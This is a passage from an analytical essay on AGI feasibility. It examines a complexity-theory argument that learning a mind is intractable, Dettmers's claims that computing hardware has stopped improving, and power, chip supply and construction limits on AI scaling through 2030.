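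The physical limit on efficiency matters more to claims about machines far beyond human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argues that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which leaves plenty of room for something better. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* replies that the brain is close to the best practical design for its size and materials, and that only exotic reversible machines, which would be much larger or slower, could achieve the remaining gain. The reply is right that a theoretical limit is a poor guide to what anyone can build. But if the brain is close to the best practical design, machines will struggle to think on less than 20 watts, and that would not stop a company willing to use 700 watts.

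### The argument that learning a mind is intractable

A stronger objection is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program for it exists. But they claim to prove that nobody could find such a program by machine learning, because the search would take an unmanageable amount of computing. In their view, the program's being possible in principle is therefore of no practical use.

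They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and free use of every machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs of a situation s and something a person might do in it, drawn from a probability distribution D. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

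Here B is the set of all behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the chance that a random guess would look human. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n, so A only has to do slightly better than guessing. Ingenia also doesn't have to find A every time.

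van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of such a problem, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof links Ingenia's task to another problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be hard. In it, someone gets samples of questions with yes-or-no answers and a promise that either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. They have to say which. If Ingenia had a method that always worked, they could run it on the samples and see whether the resulting program beat the coin.

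van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system people build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

The weak point is the phrase "always worked". In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that D means human behaviour in the story but can be almost any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently in the proof. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method learns every pattern, which computer scientists already knew, whereas Ingenia needs to learn only one pattern.

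Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour with labels for photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the same reasoning would imply that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet dataset, which they learned to do in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell light pictures from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of that type are NP-hard, when many individual puzzles are easy.

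A defender could reply that human behaviour is so open-ended that D is close to arbitrary. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human-level AI as able to use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems. But Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads, since their working memory is so small. Some human behaviour is unlearnable, such as the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key. But other people can't predict that output either, and no sensible definition of AGI requires a machine to predict it.

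Children's learning is also a problem for the argument. A child picks up human behaviour within a few years, and if thinking is computation, then so is a child's learning. Ingenia can use any learning method, which should include whatever method a newborn brain uses. Children have an advantage because they can act on the world and ask questions, whereas Ingenia only gets recorded samples. But language models lack that advantage in most of their training, and they still predict what people will write far better than chance. Their success isn't a complete answer to van Rooij and colleagues, who say that performance can't scale up as situations get more complicated. However, NP-hardness describes the worst cases as problems grow without limit, and human situations have a limited size.

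Cognitive scientists generally accept what *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the Tractable Cognition thesis, that people can have only mental abilities that work in a realistic time with the resources they have. If that is right, running a human-level program is tractable, and only finding one could be intractable. Even then, the theorem covers only learning from examples of behaviour, and doesn't apply to other approaches such as copying the structure of a brain.

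Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable. To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and then show that this particular pattern is hard to learn, even for a method with well-chosen built-in assumptions.

Even a repaired proof would not by itself justify the phrase "astronomically unlikely", because proving that a problem is NP-hard doesn't establish how many steps solving it takes. Concluding that no fast method exists requires an unproven assumption, roughly that P and NP are different, meaning that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but can't be found quickly.

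A method can also fail to be fast in this sense without taking exponentially long. If the number of steps were 2 to the power of √n, for example, a problem of size 10,000 would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. That is vastly less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but still out of reach. A problem of size 400, however, would take only about a million steps. Whether a search is practical therefore depends on how quickly the time grows and how large the problem is, and NP-hardness doesn't determine either of these.

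## The argument that computing hardware has stopped improving

Physics and mathematics may allow AGI, but it would still be out of reach if it needed far more computing than people could afford and chips had stopped getting better. Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that chips have in fact stopped. He knows the subject well, since he does research on running AI models with very short numbers. His argument has six main premises:

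1. Moving data around a computer costs more than calculating with it, and the gap is growing.
2. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI runs on, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once.
3. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is close to the physical optimum.
4. Steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources.
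5. Only one or two years of scaling remain before further growth becomes physically infeasible.
6. AGI has to include physical work, and robots will have little impact on it.

### Moving data and calculating with it

The arithmetic circuits on a chip need a constant supply of numbers. The chip keeps the ones it will need soonest in caches, which are small on-chip memories. The level 1 (L1) cache sits beside the arithmetic circuits, while L2 and L3 hold more but are farther away. All three use the same technology, but the larger caches are slower because signals have farther to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but improve data movement less, so designers now give most of a chip's area to memory. Dettmers says it would be easy to make a chip that does 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOP/s), but its memory couldn't supply numbers fast enough to use that speed.

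A large model doesn't fit in the caches. Its parameters sit in separate memory chips next to the processor, and the rate at which the processor can read them is the memory bandwidth. Suppose a simple model has 100 billion parameters of 16 bits (2 bytes) each, or 200 gigabytes in total. The processor has to read every parameter once to write one token (a word or part of a word). At 4 terabytes per second, that takes a twentieth of a second, so one user can't get more than 20 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is.

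Each parameter takes part in only one multiplication and one addition per token. If the processor could do 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, it would be idle 99.8% of the time. Companies reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that the processor can fetch a parameter once and use it for all of them. With 500 users, it could in theory be busy all the time. This is one reason Dettmers thinks companies with a large user base currently run big models more efficiently. Serving users together doesn't help with the data a model stores about each conversation, because that data is different for every user.

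Shorter numbers help too. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Halving the length halves the memory a model needs and the data the processor has to move, and usually doubles the speed of arithmetic. At 4 bits, the model above takes up 50 gigabytes and can write 80 tokens per second. But shorter numbers increase rounding error, and only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit. Dettmers expects any further change of format to save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

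In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues studied 102 GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Their figures support Dettmers on memory. The rated speed of 16-bit arithmetic grew by 62% a year, while memory bandwidth grew by 23%. Per dollar, arithmetic improved by 41% a year and bandwidth by 5% to 8%. At those rates, the arithmetic a dollar buys doubles every two years, but the bandwidth takes at least nine years to double. Writing text for a few users therefore gets cheaper only slowly. Slow bandwidth growth affects training less, because the processor can use each parameter for many examples at once.

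### Whether price-performance peaked in 2018

According to Dettmers, GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He lists six one-off features since then: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves data in the background, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. But Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Nvidia introduced high-bandwidth memory and hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016, and Tensor Cores in 2017, so half of these features came before the supposed peak.

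But such features do inflate some popular measures of progress. Nvidia has reported a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024. It compared 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one, which contributes a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from a shortcut that works only when half the numbers are zero. That leaves a factor of about 130, and Tensor Cores account for part of it.

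A fairer comparison starts with Nvidia's V100, from 2017, which already had the main features: 16-bit arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory and Tensor Cores. The B200, from 2024, is about twenty times faster at 16-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the launch price of the best chip rose by about 23% a year, or fourfold over seven years. Performance per dollar therefore rose roughly fivefold, or about 25% a year. This is much slower than Nvidia's figure suggests, but it shows that performance per dollar didn't peak in 2018.

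Epoch AI measures performance per dollar by dividing the total performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by their total cost. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it rose by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, so someone looking at the data then could reasonably have thought that progress had stalled. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200.

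Most of this growth does not come from lower precision. Epoch multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise a chip's score. The exception is the GB300, the Blackwell chip that companies spent the most on in late 2025.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, at its early 2023 price | 0.63 |
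| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300, as Epoch AI reports it | 2.33 |
| Nvidia GB300, without its extra 4-bit speed | about 1.5 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this type of chip does 4-bit arithmetic about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, when the usual ratio is two. Epoch seems to have used the 4-bit speed, because it reports that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a 2016 chip. The 4-bit speed gives a ratio of about 184, and the 8-bit speed gives 118. Without the extra 4-bit speed, the GB300 is worse value than the GB200, and refitting Epoch's trend gives growth of about 40% a year. Lower precision therefore accounts for nearly a fifth of the reported growth rate. The extra speed is still useful to anyone whose work can be done with 4-bit numbers.

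Epoch also uses peak speeds and leaves out the cost of the rest of the server. It prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, but Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes a large profit margin. This difference in pricing explains part of the gap at the bottom of the table. It also means price-performance could improve without better engineering if competition forced Nvidia to accept a smaller margin.

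Dettmers could still object that most of the Blackwell gain came from adding silicon. The B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, whereas the H100 has one. Since the B200 is 2.25 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, each piece is only about an eighth faster than the H100's. He accepts that better packaging and memory can still help a little. But if engineers keep finding one-off improvements every few years, buyers still see a steady trend. To show that the trend is over, Dettmers would need to show that no such improvements remain, and his case for that is convincing only for number formats.

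### Chips that sit idle

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers a week later that software could get much more out of existing chips. According to Together AI's summary of his post, training runs for leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and inference often stays below 10%. He thinks better software, designed together with the hardware, could raise performance by an order of magnitude.

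Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would give a fivefold gain. Fu's tenfold gain is possible if developers also use shorter numbers. For example, raising utilisation to 50% would give a factor of 2.5, and training in 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could give up to another factor of four. But these gains are also one-off. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, so even full utilisation would equal only one year of growth at that rate.

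Low utilisation also partly supports Dettmers, because processors spend much of their idle time waiting for data. If the wait comes from the distance between memory and processor, software can reduce it but not remove it. But companies choose to accept some of the waste. Trask argues in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that a company in a race would rather spend $100 million to train a model in three months than $10 million to train it in eight. If so, companies could recover part of the lost performance once saving money mattered more than finishing first.

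Fu also argues that released models lag behind the hardware, since developers trained them on the chips available months or years earlier. Epoch AI's sales figures show that companies spent about $137 billion on the two main Blackwell chips through the end of 2025, about 60% of it in the last six months of that year. Many of those chips were probably not yet in use when Dettmers published his post in December 2025, so the models he found disappointing were little evidence of what Blackwell would make possible.

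### Whether the transformer is close to optimal

Dettmers thinks that useful information processing requires both combining nearby pieces of information and bringing in information from farther away. A transformer does the first in its feed-forward layers and the second with "attention", which lets each token draw on earlier ones. He believes that this is nearly the most efficient way to do both, and that rival designs can bring only small gains because they address the same problem.

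He does not measure how far the transformer is from the optimum. More importantly, his claim is about how efficiently a chip can run the transformer, and two transformers of the same size and speed can still differ greatly in ability if one had better training data or a better training method.

Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives an example. From May 2024 to May 2026, the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory, but the score of the best openly available model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on an index of model ability. The hardware for running the models hardly changed, although the data centres for training them improved a great deal. The newer model fitted on the laptop partly because someone had compressed many of its parameters to about 2 bits each, so using fewer bits per number still helped, at least where memory was the limit.

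Developers can also fit the design of a model to a particular chip. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel says that DeepSeek did this for Nvidia's Hopper generation, and that many twofold gains from such work can compound to a hundredfold. A hundredfold gain would take between six and seven doublings, and nobody can be sure that so many remain. But even two or three would suggest that the design is not yet close to optimal.

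In *The best model for your team?*, a later podcast interview, Dettmers allows that brains might be more efficient than today's computers. He objects to using them because nobody can copy a biological brain and sell it as a reliable product. This is a sensible commercial point, but it means the optimum applies to a particular kind of digital machine rather than to computation in general.

### What a small exponent costs

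The premise that linear progress needs exponential resources has good support in AI. Researchers have found that a model's error falls with training compute roughly according to a scaling law of the form

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is training compute, and L∞ is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The constants a and α come from fitting the formula to data. To divide the removable part of the error by r, a developer must multiply compute by r^(1/α).

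Suppose α is 0.05. Cutting the removable error by 10% then takes (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.2 times as much compute. Cutting what remains by another 10% takes a further factor of 8.2, for a total of about 67. Halving the removable error takes 2²⁰, or about a million times as much compute. If α were 0.1, halving it would take only 1,024 times as much, so the compute required is very sensitive to α.

Dettmers says that developers used to avoid this problem because GPUs improved exponentially, which kept costs roughly linear. He says that costs have become exponential now that GPUs have stopped improving. But costs were already growing exponentially. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year while training compute has risen fivefold a year, so most of the growth in compute came from higher spending.

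This makes AI progress less dependent on better chips than Dettmers suggests. With α at 0.05 and compute growing fivefold a year, each 10% cut in the removable error takes 1.3 years. If price-performance stopped improving but spending kept rising 3.5-fold a year, each cut would take 1.7 years. This fairly modest delay depends on spending growth that can't continue for long, because electricity and finance will eventually limit it.

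The formula also describes errors in predicting text, which aren't the same as failures at bookkeeping or research. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Dettmers would predict a linear rise like this while compute grows exponentially. But among models without reasoning, the best score has risen by only 6 points a year. A new way of training and using models therefore more than doubled the rate of progress, although the long-run trend in training compute was the same.

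Dettmers's evidence from other fields is weaker. He points to particle physics, where experiments cost billions of dollars and have failed to explain dark matter. He also cites a theoretical physicist who told him that all work in the field is either incremental or about made-up problems. But he accepts that people can delay diminishing returns by switching to a problem that depends less on earlier ones. Reasoning models look like such a switch.

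His claim about exponential costs applies to the best model at any time, but the cost of reaching a fixed standard has been falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. If AGI is also a fixed standard, the first system to reach it could be extremely expensive and later ones much cheaper.

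### The predictions for 2026

Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He also expected that in 2026 or 2027 companies would run out of ways to improve racks, the cabinets of connected chips that work as one machine. On X he had suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau in AI progress.

There was some reason for pessimism in 2025. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recalls that OpenAI released a huge new model in February 2025 and announced within two months that it would withdraw it. By July the public could no longer use it. The withdrawal suggests that the extra size was not worth the cost of running the model.

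Results from the first year count against a plateau. For example, the best score in ARC-AGI-3's standard harness rose from below 1% to 62.7% within the year. That improvement could have come from better methods as well as scale, so it isn't direct evidence that scaling still works.

Companies have kept adding computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute was growing fivefold a year, and the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch expects one of Meta's data centres to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, just after Dettmers's two years end. However, the growth rates are averages over several years, so they could hide a recent slowdown.

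Dettmers's prediction about chips is still untested, because Epoch's price-performance data end in 2025. His prediction about racks is hard to test without an agreed measure of how good a rack is. In the podcast interview, he added a clearer forecast that the price of tokens would fall a little further and then rise as demand outgrew the supply of computing. He said this could happen "very soon" but gave no date.

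### If every hardware premise were true

Suppose that price-performance never improves again and that scaling ends in December 2027. At the recent rate, training compute would have grown about 25-fold in the two years before then. Companies would still have the chips and could keep training models with that much compute. AGI would be infeasible only if it needed more.

Dettmers sets a limit on the supply of physical compute, but he never says how much AGI would need, and nothing in his post helps the reader estimate it. If AGI needs ten times the compute that developers used in late 2025, it could arrive within his limits, provided that compute is enough to produce it. If it needs a million times as much, his premises would be a strong reason to think that today's methods will fail.

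He also rules out little algorithmic progress, because better data and training methods would help even if nobody ever improved on the transformer. "Never" is much stronger than his hardware argument supports, because the limits he describes apply to digital chips with separate memory, and he gives no reason why people couldn't develop another kind of machine over the next century.

The premise about physical work doesn't close the gap in the argument. Dettmers argues that robots learn according to similar scaling laws but that collecting data in the physical world costs too much. This is a serious obstacle under definitions that include physical tasks, but it is a shortage of data rather than computing power. He then says that most of the unsolved problems in robotics, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, aren't worth solving economically. But he includes physical work because it makes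 up the largest part of the economy, and robots can't yet do most of that work, so the two claims are hard to reconcile.

Dettmers has a better case against the idea that an AGI would improve itself at an ever faster rate. Such a system would still need chips, memory and experiments, and it would face the same diminishing returns as human engineers. This is a good reason to doubt such acceleration, but a machine could match people at most work without it, so the argument doesn't count against AGI itself.

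### Where Dettmers and Fu agree

When the two men discussed their posts on FirstMark's podcast in January 2026, they still disagreed about how much more performance the hardware could provide. They agreed that AI's impact will come from useful systems spreading through the economy, and they expected more variety in chips, more small specialised models, and designs that go beyond the standard transformer. The last expectation is slightly at odds with Dettmers's post, where he writes that rival designs can bring only minimal gains.

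Both were enthusiastic about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Fu said agents were already good enough to help with GPU kernels, the low-level programs that control the chips, which he considers one of the hardest kinds of programming. Dettmers tells people to "use agents or be left behind", though he doesn't think they help with everything. He once built a system of agents to handle his email, timed himself, and found that ordinary Gmail was faster.

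Dettmers and Fu disagree less about hardware than the titles of their posts suggest. In the later interview, Dettmers repeated that the gains from individual GPUs were exhausted, but said "a lot of innovation" was still happening in how racks of computers work together. Fu also expects much of the improvement to come from using existing chips better. The main difference is that Dettmers thinks such gains will run out within a year or two, while Fu thinks today's systems are still far from their limits.

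## Electricity, chip supply and money as limits on growth

Dettmers expects further scaling to become physically infeasible within a year or two, but he doesn't work out how much electricity or how many chips the next models would need. Other forecasters estimate how much of each input a developer could get by some date, convert that into FLOP, and see which input runs out first.

### How Epoch AI looked for the tightest limit

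The best-known forecast of this kind is *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), in which Epoch AI examined power, chips, data and latency (unavoidable delays within a training run). Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, and GPT-4 had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that growth continued, the largest run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

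Epoch's power estimate, for example, starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs about 1,700 watts once cooling, networking and other equipment are included, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected the chips of 2030 to be four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, which leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or nearly 6 gigawatts (GW). That is roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

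Epoch then estimated that American data centre capacity, which was about 40 GW, could reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company held a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, it would have about 8 GW. That is slightly more than enough, though the company would probably have to spread the run over several sites.

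| Constraint | Epoch AI's range for 2030 | Largest training run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

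Latency matters because training is a long series of steps. In each step, signals pass forward and then backward through the model's layers in order, and the next step can't start until they finish. Developers can process more text per step, but beyond a certain point this helps less and less. A training run of a given duration therefore has a maximum useful size, however many chips the developer owns.

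The range for data depends heavily on what counts as data. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text. That text alone would support a training run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the target. The rest of the data would have to come from images, audio and video, or from text that AI systems generate.

Epoch concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. This is likely rather than certain because the low ends of Epoch's ranges for power, chips and data all fall below the target. But Epoch deliberately based its estimate of power supply on utilities' and analysts' existing growth forecasts, and a company willing to pay for new power stations could get more.

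### Later forecasts and the largest site today

Two forecasts from 2025 point to a similar scale, but they aren't independent, because Epoch AI wrote one and helped with the other. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates to training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which would need around 10 GW of power and some $200 billion of hardware. Epoch considered investment the largest uncertainty. It also cautioned that scaling trends can't predict when AGI will arrive, since nobody knows how much more scaling it needs.

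The other forecast is EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), from the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the American power industry. EPRI assumed that training compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, that efficiency would improve by 33% to 52%, and that runs would get 10% to 20% longer. Dividing the first figure by the midpoints of the other two gives the growth in power:

4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6

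EPRI forecast that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW, up from about 100 MW in early 2025. The range reflects uncertainty in the growth rates. EPRI estimated how much power developers will want without modeling limits on supply, and it considered it unclear whether a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030.

Suppose that the owner of Colossus 2 used the whole site, with its capacity of 1.5 million H100s, for one training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100, the run would take

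1.5 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about a fortieth of the 2030 figure and roughly in line with the trend. EPRI estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released in February 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from there gives about 7 × 10²⁷ by November 2026.

A fortyfold increase takes a little over five doublings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this continues, a single site could do the 2030 run, on the same assumptions, around the end of 2029. But the trend would put the record at about 6 million H100s by January 2028, and Epoch expects the Meta site to have only 3.7 million by then, so the trend will slow unless someone opens a larger site. Developers could make up some of the difference by training for longer, using 8-bit arithmetic or combining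 sites.

Chip supply is another limit. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows fivefold a year, but the capacity of newly sold chips grows only 2.5-fold. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by using a larger share of it. In 2025, according to *AI in 2030*, the largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity. If both growth rates continue and runs don't get longer, that share will double every year and reach 80% in 2030. No company is likely to get close to that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20% to 30% in 2025, for all purposes. So fivefold growth will probably have to end before 2030, even if there is plenty of electricity, unless chip production speeds up.

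### The case that power will run short

Jensen Huang argued in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, partly because it builds power stations much faster than the United States. The American grid is slow to expand. Epoch reported in a 2024 study that new transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete and that new power plants wait an average of five years for permission to connect. Transformers, which change the voltage so that a site can use the power, can take two years to arrive.

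Shortages have since become worse. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips tightened over the past year, while the number of proposed data centres strained planning systems and delayed grid connections. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity consumption that year, according to the agency's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

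In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 in 2025. Enlit World reports that the agency expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 terawatt-hours that year, three times the 2025 level. The IEA's outlook for 2030 stayed close to the previous year's, although spending had risen sharply. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains are limiting the near-term outlook.

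These figures leave room for a very large training run. A total of 465 terawatt-hours a year averages 53 GW. A 10 GW run would use about a fifth of that while it lasted, and a 16 GW run, the top of EPRI's range, would use less than a third.

The IEA's electricity projections do imply slower growth in computing overall. Tripling electricity use in five years means growth of about 25% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, so total AI computing could grow about 1.7-fold a year (1.25 × 1.4). Over five years that is a 16-fold increase, compared with nearly 100-fold if the recent growth of 2.5 times a year continued.

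### The case that power only costs more

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that American power supply stayed flat for decades mainly because demand did. Real electricity prices barely rose, which isn't what one would expect if people had wanted far more power than the country could build. Epoch took an aggressive forecast of 100 GW for American AI by 2030 and looked for ways to supply it:

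- **Gas.** Two of the three largest turbine makers, GE Vernova and Siemens, plan to produce more than 200 GW of turbines in total by 2030. Small turbines based on jet engines can cost over 50% more than the usual kind, but can be running 18 to 24 months after the order instead of 36 to 48.
- **Solar.** Americans install about 40 GW of solar panels a year. Five years of this could support perhaps 40 GW of data centres, because the sun doesn't always shine.
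- **Spare capacity.** Utilities build the grid for the hottest afternoons, so it has power to spare most of the time. One study Epoch cites found room for 76 GW of data centres if they cut their annual use by just 0.25%, at the moments of highest demand.

Companies already work around some limits on electricity supply. xAI, for example, rented gas turbines before its grid connection was ready and bought a gas plant overseas to take apart and import.

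Epoch's main argument is that power is a small part of the cost of a leading data centre, where the chips cost about ten times as much. If the price of power tripled, the combined cost would rise by about 18%, which a company racing its rivals would probably pay. Epoch therefore expects power shortages to delay construction by "months — but not years".

The total depends on power sources that may not all deliver. Turbine makers sell worldwide, and American buyers provided only 20% to 40% of the leading makers' revenue in 2024. Epoch acknowledges that nobody has tried flexible demand on anything like this scale. Power may also account for more of the total cost. In its 2024 study, Epoch put the cost of building and running gas plants for an H100 at up to 20% of the chip's price. It expected this share to reach 40% by 2030 because computing per dollar was improving faster than computing per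 watt, so each dollar of chips would need more power. At 40%, tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost of chips and power by 57%.

So far, construction has kept pace. The largest power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. But these figures describe the few sites with the best access to power, and plans can far exceed what has been built. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, compared with more than 9 GW projected for 2029.

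Companies can also divide a training run among sites so that no single grid has to supply all the power. Each site processes part of the data for a training step, and the sites then exchange and combine their updates to the model's parameters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a 10 GW example with about a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres.

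Data centres can be far apart and still share a large training run. In a 2024 study, Epoch considered sites on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where the speed of light in glass would make each exchange take 0.11 seconds. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million exchanges, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP if the connections could carry the data. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several metropolitan areas.

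### Memory and packaging

Making more processors doesn't necessarily produce more AI chips, because each processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and another plant has to join the memory and processor in one package. Memory and packaging were scarce in 2024, but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had plenty of capacity for the processors themselves. Epoch calculated that two million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's output on the relevant production line.

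TSMC planned to more than double its chip-packaging capacity during 2024 and then increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Production of memory for AI chips was forecast to grow by around 45% to 60% a year, partly because manufacturers were switching from ordinary memory chips. From such figures, Epoch projected that the number of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year. It also considered an extreme case in which TSMC used all its most advanced lines for AI chips until 2030 and the other shortages disappeared. This would raise the limit on the size of a training run about tenfold.

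Chip production has grown rapidly since then. Google designs its AI chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of two million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. By comparison, analysts expected Nvidia to ship at most two million H100s in all of 2024. The IEA still lists memory and packaging among the bottlenecks in 2026, but production can grow rapidly and still fall short of demand.

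New factories would be the slowest step. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the estimates rise with the size of the investment:

| What a company has to do | Approximate investment | Time before it can use the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
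| Build a very large data centre and its power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly a year to construction. Epoch thinks investors will want to see what one generation of AI earns before they pay for the next, so longer construction also means longer waits between investment decisions. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was on course to have a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, and that these delays would push the date to about 2035.

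That slowdown hasn't appeared in spending yet. Epoch's forecast started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but in November 2026 Epoch estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Companies can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it built the first Colossus in 122 days.

### Who pays

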